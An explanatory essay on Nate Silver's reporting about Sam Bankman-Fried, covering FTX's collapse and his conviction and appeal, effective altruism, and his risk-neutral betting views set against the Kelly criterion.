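# Nate Silver on Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's collapse and effective altruism

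## FTX's collapse and Silver's interviews with Bankman-Fried

Nate Silver is an American statistician known for forecasting elections. He created the website FiveThirtyEight, later sold it, and now publishes his forecasts in a newsletter. He has also played poker professionally. His book *On the Edge* (2024) is about people who take large risks for a living. One of its central figures is Sam Bankman-Fried, who started the crypto exchange FTX and is now serving 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers, investors and lenders. Silver interviewed him before FTX failed in November 2022, in the weeks afterward, and again while Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial.

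### The exchange and the trading firm

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he started in 2017, was a trading firm that bet on cryptocurrencies with its own money and borrowed money. FTX, which followed in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited dollars or coins and traded with one another. FTX held the deposits and collected fees. At its height, it was the second-largest crypto exchange in the world, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

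Bankman-Fried had promised FTX's customers that their deposits would be secure and used only for their own transactions on the exchange. His trading firm, Alameda, could nonetheless draw on those deposits. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and wrote much of its code, testified at the trial that the software let Alameda's account fall far below zero, with a credit limit that eventually reached $65 billion. A negative balance was in effect a loan from the other customers, whether or not they knew about it. FTX automatically closed the positions of ordinary customers who ran out of collateral.

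In mid-2022 crypto prices dropped and Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, so Alameda paid them with FTX deposits. Confino (2024) writes in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Bankman-Fried had overextended himself on Alameda's bets and rushed to cover them when they failed. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than $8 billion from customers to hide the deficit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. The appeal judges wrote that he had also spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments.

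On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of an Alameda balance sheet, which showed that much of the firm's apparent wealth was a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within a week FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried resigned, and John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, took over as chief executive.

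### Conviction, appeal and pardon request

A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The main witnesses were his former colleagues Wang, the engineer Nishad Singh, and Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. According to Crowdfund Insider's *US Appeals Court Upholds Conviction of Disgraced FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried*, they testified that he directed the mixing of funds and the falsification of records while assuring the public that the money was safe. At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. He ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion, which is close to the total of those losses.

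On 12 June 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) is dated 4 August but reports the June ruling, and an editor's note corrects the timing. The date of his Supreme Court petition also fits a June ruling. Defendants normally have 90 days from an appeal court's judgment to petition, and he filed on 10 September, the ninetieth day after 12 June. A denial of rehearing in August would have restarted the 90 days.

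In his petition, Bankman-Fried asks the justices to consider whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether so large a forfeiture is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's response was due on 16 November. In late October the docket showed no date for the justices to decide whether to hear the case.

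Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a pardon. The Justice Department's website listed the request in June 2026, according to *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (The Straits Times, 2026). He had not been pardoned by 22 October, when *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (McKay, 2026) described a prison interview with *The Economist* in which he still hoped for a pardon. The article calls the prospect an "uphill battle".

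### The claim that customers could have been made whole

In that interview Bankman-Fried again maintained his innocence. He said FTX was a legitimate business that suffered a bank run and had enough assets to pay everyone, but could not turn them into cash in the one week when everyone asked. This is usually called being solvent but illiquid. His mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, argues the case at length in *Breaking My Silence* (2026). She writes that Alameda borrowed the customers' money, that FTX's terms of service apparently allowed the borrowing, and that the assets to repay it were always there. She says 98 percent of customers already have their money back.

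The payouts lend this some support. By the summer of 2026, the bankruptcy estate listed cumulative payments of 105 percent on the customer claims it had accepted as valid, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Some claims remain in dispute, so the rate does not mean that every customer has been paid.

The 105 percent is based on each claim's dollar value at the prices of 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market. A bitcoin was worth roughly $16,900 that day, so a customer who had kept one at FTX would receive about $17,700. In December 2024 the price of a bitcoin passed $100,000. Some of the money for the payouts also came from investments that became valuable only later. Molly White, whose newsletter has followed the case, singles out FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic. The repayments therefore reflect what the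 assets fetched after a recovery, not what they were worth during the run.

White calls Bankman-Fried's definition of solvency novel, which seems a little harsh, since "more assets than liabilities" is close to the ordinary balance-sheet test. The harder problem is valuing assets that nobody could have sold at the listed price that week.

The courts did not need to settle this. On appeal, Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that the investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. According to ABC News, the judges answered that the fraud was complete as soon as he transferred customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. They drew on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision which held that using a material lie to get a victim's money is fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to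 cause a loss. White records that at the oral argument in November 2025, Judge Maria Araújo Kahn had observed that the lies were about liquidity, not solvency, since he had told people that their money was safe and that nobody was using it.

Kaplan had made much the same point at the sentencing, when he said that a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins does not earn a lighter sentence by repaying it from his winnings. On this view, whether Bankman-Fried committed the crime does not depend on the quality of his bets, which interests Silver a great deal.

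### Effective altruism, the River and the Village

Until FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried was one of the largest funders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with money or a career. He said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, Silver named him and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as EA's major funders.

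Bankman-Fried also called himself a utilitarian. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Many effective altruists reject it as a complete theory of ethics, but they and utilitarians both compare acts by how much good they do, and someone who thinks this way can easily come to treat a larger fortune as a larger amount of good.

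Silver fits all this into his account of two rival American elites, the River and the Village. The River consists of analytical, competitive risk-takers such as poker players, traders, venture capitalists, founders and effective altruists. They tend to be contrarian, like explicit models, and judge a choice by its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Village is the mostly left-of-centre establishment of government, media and academia. People in the River think the Village makes everything political, while people in the Village associate the River with unrestrained capitalism. Silver places himself in the River, as Confino notes, though he has worked among Villagers for years.

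Bankman-Fried belonged to several parts of the River at once, as a trader, a founder and a donor. *Nate Silver’s risky business*, Michael Rosen's review of the book in the Washington Examiner, quotes Silver's remark that Bankman-Fried "might have been the president of it". This is awkward for Silver, who mostly admires the River. If Bankman-Fried reasoned as Riverians do and ended up committing fraud, their reasoning may be partly to blame, but Riverians can disown him if he only talked that way and calculated badly. Silver's interviews with him are the book's main new evidence on which explanation is right.

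### Five or six conversations

Silver told 80,000 Hours that he spoke with Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy. The first talks were over Zoom, while FTX was still successful. In one interview from this period, Bankman-Fried told him that anyone unwilling to risk ruining their life was doing it wrong.

They also met at a donor dinner at Eleven Madison Park, a Manhattan restaurant with three Michelin stars. Confino gives no date, but the dinner almost certainly took place before the collapse, because afterwards Bankman-Fried stayed in the Bahamas until his extradition and then lived under house arrest in California. The restaurant's menu was entirely plant-based in those years, which would have suited Bankman-Fried, a vegan who gave money to animal causes.

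The strangest of the meetings was in the Bahamas in December 2022. It must have taken place by the 12th, when police arrested Bankman-Fried. He had resigned a month earlier and handed the company to bankruptcy lawyers. He no longer had any authority over it, but he still had access to the exchange's live trading records. "This cannot get out right now," he told Silver. Silver was shocked, then worked out that Bankman-Fried was imagining somebody would restart FTX, with himself in a central role.

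His mother's account supports the hope, but not the secrecy. According to *Breaking My Silence*, he was working around the clock in those same days with the liquidators appointed by the Bahamian authorities, trying to restart the exchange so that customers could withdraw. A restart was not far-fetched in itself, since Ray's own team explored one during 2023 and gave it up only in January 2024. It also fits the solvency claim, because an exchange that reopened and survived until prices recovered might have paid everyone without a bankruptcy. But the role he had reserved for himself looks unrealistic, days before his arrest and while Ray was telling the courts that he had never seen such a failure of corporate controls. In Confino's summary, Silver thought Bankman-Fried seemed unaware of the gravity of what he had done.

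The last meeting for which Silver gives a date was at Bankman-Fried's parents' home near Stanford, four or five months before the trial opened in October 2023, which puts it in May or June. Bankman-Fried was living there with an ankle monitor, and Silver asked him about a hypothetical plea deal, among other things.

Silver describes several different "Sams" from these interviews. Rosen's review lists three: "Talking Shop Sam", "Sneaky Sam", and one with nothing left to give, whose name the magazine prints with asterisks. With these labels, Silver admits that the interviews never produced one steady character. He suggests an explanation, which he marks as speculative, that Bankman-Fried, who describes himself as being on the autism spectrum, may have adopted a persona to cope with public life and then forgotten that it was one.

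Silver saw more of Bankman-Fried than most writers did, but Bankman-Fried was talking to other journalists too. He was pleading his case, and by his mother's account he made himself available to any serious journalist who might listen and offered them hundreds of pages of documents and analyses. On 1 December 2022, perhaps only days before Silver's visit, he spoke for three hours with a reporter from a national newspaper. In August 2023 Judge Kaplan sent him to jail after finding that he had probably tried to tamper with witnesses, in one instance by sharing Ellison's private writings with *The New York Times*. Fried believes the judge was silencing her son.

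Silver says that Bankman-Fried lied several times at the trial and contradicted things he had told Silver earlier. The interviews are probably most useful for showing those contradictions, because they record what Bankman-Fried claimed at a given date, which anyone can compare with his sworn testimony. His conduct is also better evidence than his explanations. He kept a way to view FTX's records after losing his post and wanted nobody to know, which counts against him whatever his reasons were, although readers depend on Silver's account of the scene. A representative for Bankman-Fried declined to comment to Confino.

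Bankman-Fried's statements about his own appetite for risk are harder to assess. Silver gives some weight to their consistency over the years, but a practised liar can be consistent too. The statements from before the collapse deserve more trust because he was not yet defending himself in public, though a reputation for boldness probably helped him with investors. After November 2022, he had good reason to want Silver to see him as a gambler who had lost, since that sounds less guilty than having stolen. Ellison, Wang and Singh, who testified before the jury, were better witnesses to what he knew when he moved the deposits.

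## Bankman-Fried's coin flip and the risk of ruin

People in the River judge a choice by its expected value, or average outcome. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 is worth $5 on this measure, although its holder will receive either $50 or nothing. The measure suits poker players, because over thousands of hands their results come close to the average. It is much less obviously suited to a bet that somebody can lose only once.

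The economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet of that kind in January 2022, ten months before FTX failed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen first asked whether a Benthamite (a strict utilitarian) should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person considers only the expected value, not how widely the outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth, by adding a second one somewhere else, and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

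Bankman-Fried first specified that the two Earths had to be in universes that never interact. Otherwise, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and doubling the planets would not double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but was then willing to "take the pure hypothetical". The official transcript contains no plain "yes" to the game, although *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) quotes a looser version that includes a "yeah". But when Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence", which strongly suggests that he was willing to keep playing.

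Silver tells the story a little differently. He told 80,000 Hours that the odds were 50/50 and the prize was a world "2x plus some epsilon" as good, where epsilon means a tiny amount. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), he told Cowen that the prize was 2.00001 times. Neither figure comes from the 2022 conversation, but they are close to what Caroline Ellison told the jury. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she testified that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, provided that heads made it more than twice as good. Silver may have merged the two accounts. His version is more extreme because it raises the average outcome by only 0.0005 percent a round, compared with 2 percent in Cowen's, but a risk-neutral player would accept both.

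### Ten rounds of double or nothing

At Cowen's odds, the expected number of Earths after one round is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0, or 1.02. Each further round multiplies the average by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22. But the player must win all ten rounds to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. A player who wins all ten has 1,024 Earths. After twenty rounds, the average is about 1.49 and the chance of survival is about one in 700,000.

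A risk-neutral player has no reason to stop after ten rounds or twenty, because playing one more always has an expected value 2 percent higher than stopping. But if he never stops, he is certain to lose everything, even though each decision to continue has the higher expected value. Bankman-Fried's reply to Cowen works only if the number of rounds is fixed, because the enormously valuable existence then remains possible, though extremely unlikely.

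Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a casino that flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the number of possible prizes is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. Hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. That value comes almost entirely from prizes so rare that a person could play for a lifetime without winning one.

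Bankman-Fried knew of a related mathematical problem. When Cowen asked a moment later where his utilitarianism might fail, he said that it "works really nicely as long as all the numbers are finite" and that nobody had a good account of infinities. He was thinking of infinite happiness rather than endless games.

Bankman-Fried applied the same reasoning to his own life when he spoke with Silver. Silver told Cowen that Bankman-Fried was almost proud of his high risk of ruin, which included the risk of becoming a laughingstock. His reason, as Silver paraphrased it for 80,000 Hours, was that a person who never risks destroying himself isn't maximising his expected value enough. Confino reports a milder analogy Bankman-Fried used, that somebody who never misses a flight is getting to the airport too early. That is sensible advice about flights, because a traveller who misses one loses an afternoon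 and can book another, but a bettor who has lost everything can't place the next bet.

### The Kelly criterion

Gamblers who expect to bet again have a standard way of handling this. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money they should stake on a favourable bet to make it grow as fast as possible over the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, the share is f = 2p − 1, which comes to 2 percent when the chance of winning is 51 percent and 20 percent when it is 60 percent. Cowen's game requires the player to stake 100 percent every time, which is fifty times the Kelly amount for a 51 percent chance.

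The formula follows from the fact that a win multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series, a share p of the bets are wins, so the growth rate per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. This is highest at f = 2p − 1. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, it works out as follows.

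| Share staked on each flip | Change in average wealth per flip | Long-run growth per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1% | +0.9% |
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | +4% | +2.0% |
| 39% | +7.8% | about zero |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | +20% | total loss |

The average result keeps rising with the stake, up to 100 percent. Long-run growth peaks at 20 percent and turns negative above about 39 percent, even though the coin still favours the bettor. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, uses the same coin with $100 to start and 300 flips. Betting a flat $1 each time brings an expected gain of $60. In a typical run of 180 heads and 120 tails, a bettor who stakes 20 percent of his current money on every flip finishes with about $42,000. If he stakes 50 percent, the same run leaves him with less than a cent, but his average result is around $260 trillion because a few extraordinarily lucky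 runs raise the average.

Silver says on pages 396–400 of *On the Edge* that most gamblers find even the Kelly stake too aggressive and bet only a quarter to a half of it, according to *Art of risking everything*, finance blogger Varma's reflections on the book. Betting less makes sense because a full Kelly bettor has roughly an even chance of seeing his money halve at some point. Halving the stake cuts that chance to about one in eight and reduces growth by only a quarter. A smaller stake also leaves room for error, since gamblers misjudge their odds. If the coin in the table really lands heads 55 percent of the time, a bettor who stakes 20 percent of his money on each flip gets no long-run growth. This risk applies to Bankman-Fried, whom Silver considers a poor judge of odds.

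In the 80,000 Hours interview, Silver left out the formula and described the principle as maximising the expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. His example was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which Silver put at about $50 billion. It may have been a bad buy, but it was never likely to bankrupt Musk.

### The case for a donor who ignores risk

Bankman-Fried understood Kelly's rule and had serious reasons for rejecting it. Kelly himself wrote that the rule had nothing to do with how a gambler values money. It shows how to make wealth grow fastest over many bets, and a gambler may have another goal. Most people do care about risk when the money is for themselves, because a first million would change their lives far more than a tenth. Haghani and White, who manage investments, imagine a bet with a 1 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. They think most affluent people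 would bet between 0.1 and 1 percent of their wealth. Kelly's rule also gives about 1 percent, while a risk-neutral investor would bet everything.

A donor's position is different. If $5,000 pays for malaria nets in one village, another $5,000 pays for nets in the next, and the people there matter just as much. When each extra dollar does as much good as the last, economists call the donor's utility linear, and only a bet's average outcome matters. "More good is more good," Bankman-Fried told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in April 2022. In the same interview, he guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for the money.

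Bankman-Fried had set out the mathematics in a December 2020 Twitter thread, which Haghani and White reproduce. Someone with $100,000 is offered a 10 percent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion gives a bet of $10,000, but Bankman-Fried wrote that he would bet more like $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear". He argued that trillions of dollars are already available for the world's problems, so a donor should maximise the expected logarithm of the sum of his own wealth and a trillion dollars. Winning or losing a few million then hardly changes how much good another dollar does, so the donor is close to risk-neutral.

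The argument gets stronger with many donors. Suppose 10,000 donors each play ten rounds of double or nothing with separate coins and a 51 percent chance of winning each round. About 12 survive, each with 1,024 times the original stake. Together they hold about 12,200 stakes, up from the group's original 10,000. Donors who stuck to Kelly would have about 10,040. Varma makes the same comparison between a river of risk-neutral founders and a river of Kelly bettors. Almost all the founders go broke, but on average they are much richer than the Kelly bettors. He adds that this is an odd ideal for people whom Silver describes as competitive, since nearly every one of them loses. Silver also cites a blog post in which, by Varma's account, the economist Brad DeLong consoles the ruined bettor with the idea that a copy of him has won in some parallel universe. Varma calls this "closer to theology than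 to finance", which seems right, since the copy's winnings don't help the charities that depended on the bettor in this universe.

For Bankman-Fried the case runs into trouble over the size of the pot. Wiblin's reply, in the interview with Silver, is that the causes Bankman-Fried said he cared about most, such as the risks from advanced AI, were small fields. A donor with $1 billion can fund much of what he wants there. With $10 billion he struggles to find anything else worth funding, so Wiblin could not see why anyone would risk ruin for a trillion. (Wiblin had been more receptive in April 2022, when he agreed on air that a donor should be more or less risk-neutral. He published a clarification after the collapse.)

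Under Bankman-Fried's own formula, whether to take a bet depends heavily on how much other money goes to the donor's causes. Suppose a donor with $10 billion can double it or lose it all. If the other money comes to $1 trillion, he should accept any chance of winning above about 50.2 percent, so he should take a 51 percent bet. If it comes to $10 billion, he needs a chance of at least 63 percent and should refuse that bet. The $1 trillion figure may be defensible for global poverty, but it was about 100 times too high for the niche causes, which Bankman-Fried talked about most.

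Silver counts Bankman-Fried as one of effective altruism's two major funders, so when his bet failed, there weren't many other donors whose gains could make up the loss. A single rich donor can get similar protection by spreading his fortune over many unrelated bets, but Bankman-Fried had most of his in one exchange, one trading firm and the tokens they held, all of which depended on crypto prices.

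The reasoning also counts going broke as zero, the worst possible outcome. That is roughly true for a donor who gambles with his own savings. Haghani and White say they are discussing a man's taste for risk with his own money, and that nothing in their discussion excuses misusing anyone else's. FTX's customers had not agreed to the gamble, and even a perfectly risk-neutral utilitarian would have had to count their losses, which put the bad outcome far below zero.

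### How much risk the River takes

Varma's main complaint about the book is that Silver blurs risk neutrality with much milder risk tolerance. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, where zero means risk-neutral and most people probably fall between 1 and 10. Betting the full Kelly amount corresponds to a coefficient of 1, so the gamblers who stake a quarter to a half of Kelly are at around 2 to 4, within the ordinary range. Elsewhere, Varma says, Silver writes as if people in the River go after every bet with a positive expected value, which suggests a coefficient of zero. If Silver only means that they take a small enough slice of each favourable bet, any rational person would do the same, and the description doesn't separate the River from anybody else. Varma finished the book unsure whether a highly rational person with a coefficient of 25 belongs in the River.

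Jim Lynch, a retired insurance actuary, makes a similar objection in *Bros Behaving Badly*, published in Actuarial Review. He thinks Silver's poker players are really risk managers, who bet heavily when the odds are good and fold when they aren't, as insurers have done for centuries. He puts Bankman-Fried among the people who "harp on expected value" and ignore the probability of ruin.

The criticism is fair, and it bears on how typical Bankman-Fried was. Silver is right that poker players and effective altruists share a common language because both calculate expected values. But a professional gambler who bets half the Kelly amount has more in common with a cautious saver than with someone who would bet the planet on a coin flip. Silver seems to know this, since his remarks about ruin make the same distinction, but his map of the River doesn't show it.

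### Whether he meant it

Wiblin never believed that Bankman-Fried would act on the world-destroying coin flip. He told Silver it was "philosopher talk", the sort of thing people say in a seminar but would never do. Silver agreed that people in these circles like to provoke, and he says in the book that many who have studied philosophy talk this way. But Bankman-Fried said much the same thing throughout their conversations, so Silver thought he was "relatively serious".

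Judge Kaplan also took the coin flip seriously, and at the sentencing he described Bankman-Fried as a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprints a court report of the remark above an excerpt from Cowen's interview with Bankman-Fried.

Other evidence supports Wiblin's view. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a blog post from the month after the bankruptcy, observes that a truly risk-neutral donor would give everything to the cause with the highest expected value, whereas Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave to several. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a risk-neutral donor would also spread his money if each cause could use only a limited amount. But a donor who spreads his money for that reason accepts much of Wiblin's point about diminishing returns.

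The Twitter thread is more awkward for Bankman-Fried. With linear utility he should have bet the whole $100,000, and his trillion-dollar formula gives the same answer, but he chose to bet half. If his attitude to risk was the same at every level of wealth, that choice implies a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.76, which is closer to Kelly than to risk neutrality. He was probably just picking a round number, but his choice still doesn't fit a willingness to bet everything.

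Bankman-Fried's decisions with real money are better evidence than either. Ellison testified that he had talked about being willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip for the chance of winning slightly more, and that he ran his businesses the same way (Michigan Public, 2023). In 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into startups and other speculative investments, and asked her to model the effect on its balance sheet. She warned him that borrowing so much for this would be extremely risky. According to Weiss (2023), he said he would go ahead, and he announced the venture fund in January 2022, the same month he talked to Cowen.

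On balance, Silver's reading looks better than Wiblin's, at least for bets on the scale of a company. Nobody can test what Bankman-Fried would have done with the Earth at stake. But the $3 billion could also be explained by overconfidence rather than indifference to ruin, since even someone who dreads ruin will borrow heavily to invest if he is sure he will win. Confino reports Silver's impression that Bankman-Fried could not recognise that bitcoin might go down.

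## Whether ideas, character or miscalculation explain the fraud

Silver has three explanations for what Bankman-Fried did with his customers' deposits, and he sometimes moves between them within a single answer. Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere utilitarian who believed he should bet everything he could get hold of, including other people's money. He may have had the kind of character that let him lie easily and not fear ruin. Or he may have been bad at estimating odds.

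The three explanations predict different behaviour. If utilitarian ideas explain the fraud, Bankman-Fried should have reasoned his way to it and spent the proceeds on his causes, and other people with the same ideas should have felt the same temptation. If bad character explains it, he should have lied and gambled whether or not a good cause stood to gain. If he was prone to miscalculation, his errors should have hurt him as well as others, and they should have shown up in decisions that had nothing to do with customers' money.

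### The utilitarian case for taking the deposits

The argument from ideas runs like this:

1. The right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing.
2. Lying and stealing are wrong only because of their effects, so a large enough benefit can outweigh them.
3. Each extra dollar for good causes does as much good as the last, so a donor should maximise his average winnings and ignore the risk of ruin.
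4. A favourable bet gets better as the stake grows, and the deposits made the stake much larger.
5. Bankman-Fried's bets were favourable.

So he should have bet the deposits.

Bankman-Fried professed the first and third premises in public. On the second, Ellison testified that he thought utilitarianism didn't firmly support rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". Michael Lewis, who spent more than a year following him for the book *Going Infinite* (2023), told Freakonomics Radio that Bankman-Fried had "replaced principles with probabilities". Silver's evidence mostly concerns the third premise. He told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried ignored diminishing returns because he meant to give the money away, or because he had ambitions as expensive as buying the presidency. The latter reason isn't altruistic. When Silver described Bankman-Fried's hopes of becoming the first trillionaire or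 president, he added that he saw "some degree of pathology there", which is an explanation based on character.

The argument leaves out the depositors' losses, but the bet can still look worthwhile when they are counted. Suppose Bankman-Fried bets $8 billion of deposits at double or nothing. If he wins, he returns the deposits and gives $8 billion to his causes. If he loses, the customers lose $8 billion. A donor like him presumably thinks a dollar does far more good at a well-chosen charity than in a crypto trader's account. If it does ten times as much good, the bet looks worthwhile at any chance of winning above about 9 percent.

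The harm to the causes matters much more. If losing also destroys $10 billion that Bankman-Fried would otherwise have given away, he needs a 57 percent chance of winning. He needs a higher chance still if he counts the harm to charities that had planned around his grants and the damage to the movement's reputation. Lewis says FTX had about $1 billion in revenue even in the year it failed. If the deposits had been where they belonged, the exchange might have survived even if Alameda had gone bankrupt. That weakens an argument Bankman-Fried might have made, that his fortune was already as good as lost in mid-2022, when Alameda's lenders wanted their money back.

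With numbers like these, a utilitarian would think the fraud worthwhile only if he also overestimated his bets or his chances of getting away with it. Utilitarianism still plays some part, because it lets him decide whether to steal by weighing the expected consequences.

Bankman-Fried's spending only partly fits the theory. Lewis believes Bankman-Fried cared deeply about preventing pandemics, and Bankman-Fried put $10 million behind an expert on the subject in an Oregon congressional primary. But Ricki Heicklen, a former quantitative trader who reviewed Lewis's book for Asterisk, points out that Bankman-Fried also paid the television investor Kevin O'Leary $15 million for endorsements and a virtual lunch, explaining that "he came to us". Some people who shared Bankman-Fried's ideas also behaved differently. In April 2018 Alameda's entire management team and half its employees quit. Many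 of them were effective altruists, and they had concluded that he was dishonest, manipulative and reckless.

### Mac Aulay's account and Silver's psychology

Silver has been blunt about Bankman-Fried's character. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he chose the word "fraud" intentionally. Cowen then asked whether calling Bankman-Fried a sociopath was a way of analysing his attitude to risk or a substitute for doing so. Silver thought the term a "proper frame", because Bankman-Fried was running a giant company that held other people's deposits and investments. This reason explains why a lack of conscience would matter so much in his case, but it isn't evidence that he lacked one.

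Silver's best evidence comes from Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried and was among those who quit. She told Silver on the record that Bankman-Fried had confided that prison didn't seem so bad to him because he had self-diagnosed anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure. Someone who gets no joy from food, friends or sport has less to lose by going to jail. Silver says other confidants told him much the same, that Bankman-Fried was miserable anyway.

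Only this much is testimony, and it is Bankman-Fried's own diagnosis, reported by a former partner who thought him a liability. The rest is Silver's guesswork. On Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, he wondered whether Bankman-Fried had a self-destructive streak, and said "death wish" was a strong term but perhaps not wrong. The idea of an adopted persona is also guesswork. Silver thinks drugs played only a small part. AOL's *Meet the next New World Order*, a review of *On the Edge*, criticises the book's "amateur psychologising", and the criticism also applies to these remarks, though Silver usually says when he is speculating.

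Bankman-Fried's behaviour since his arrest is evidence against the idea that he had a death wish. He has appealed, petitioned the Supreme Court and asked for a pardon, which suggests that he minds being in prison. Longreads (2026), introducing a magazine feature about his life there, describes a man who has adapted, plays pickleball and tries to shut out reminders of the outside world. He may well have coped better than most people would, but his attempts to shut out those reminders suggest that the outside world still matters to him.

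Anhedonia also doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried took customers' savings. It could make a man indifferent to his own punishment, but plenty of unhappy people would never steal. Calling him a sociopath requires evidence of how he responded to other people's suffering, and Lewis has more of that than Silver. After the collapse, Constance Wang, FTX's chief operating officer, stayed in the Bahamas and repeatedly confronted Bankman-Fried with what he had done to his own staff, many of whom had lost their life savings. She concluded that he had "absolutely zero empathy". Her anger was justified and may have affected her judgment, but she had also worked for him for years.

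### A poor judge of odds

Silver's most frequent explanation is that Bankman-Fried, despite all his talk of expected value, was bad at estimating it. He told Carroll that Bankman-Fried "way underestimated the risk of another Bitcoin crash". That would be a remarkable mistake for someone who had traded crypto through 2018, when bitcoin lost more than 70 percent of its value. Silver thinks poker might have taught Bankman-Fried to estimate better, but Bankman-Fried told him he had never really played.

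However, Lewis says that Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried started his career, found him exceptionally good at games that required quick expected-value judgements in messy conditions. Lewis also notes that some of Bankman-Fried's gambles with customers' money seem to have turned out well. Silver's evidence of miscalculation is a handful of bad decisions, all picked out after the disaster, and nobody has checked Bankman-Fried's many stated probabilities against what happened.

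Heicklen checks one famous story from Bankman-Fried's internship at Jane Street, where interns could bet against each other and lose up to $100 a day. Bankman-Fried made a bet that paid him more the further that day's largest loss by any intern rose above $65. He then paid other interns $1 each to flip a coin with him for nearly $100. The first flip was clever because it guaranteed that somebody would lose almost $100. More flips could add nothing to his winnings from the bet, but he did three more at a dollar each. Lewis presents this as ruthless maximising that ignored people's feelings. Heicklen thinks Bankman-Fried was giving up expected value to get a reputation for humiliating his rivals. Wasting three dollars proves little about his arithmetic, but the story suggests that his image as a man who always maximised expected value was partly a performance.

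Silver's other examples come from the criminal case. Before the trial, Silver met Bankman-Fried at Bankman-Fried's parents' house and asked what he would do if prosecutors offered him two years in prison. Under this hypothetical deal, he would probably have to leave crypto, but he could later raise money and start another company. "I'd have to think about it," Bankman-Fried said. He was later sentenced to 25 years. If a conviction meant 25 years, turning down the deal would make sense only for someone at least 92 percent sure of acquittal.

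Bankman-Fried's answer about the imaginary plea offer is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. A defendant awaiting trial has good reason not to tell a journalist that he would plead guilty, and Bankman-Fried would have had to confess to something he says he didn't do. Silver himself concluded from the conversation that Bankman-Fried either assesses risk badly or has a destructive streak. The answer fits both explanations, because a man who didn't mind prison would have little reason to accept a short sentence.

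The decision to testify is a better example. A crypto lawyer whom Silver interviewed for the book thought the government had Bankman-Fried "dead to rights" after Ellison's evidence, and that taking the stand would only annoy the judge and jury. Silver reckons that testifying added 10 or 15 years to Bankman-Fried's sentence. Nobody can check that figure, although Kaplan found at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had lied on the stand. If it is right, he would have got 10 to 15 years instead of 25 by staying silent. Even if silence made conviction certain, testifying was worth it only if it gave him at least a 40 to 60 percent chance of acquittal, but the jury convicted him in four hours.

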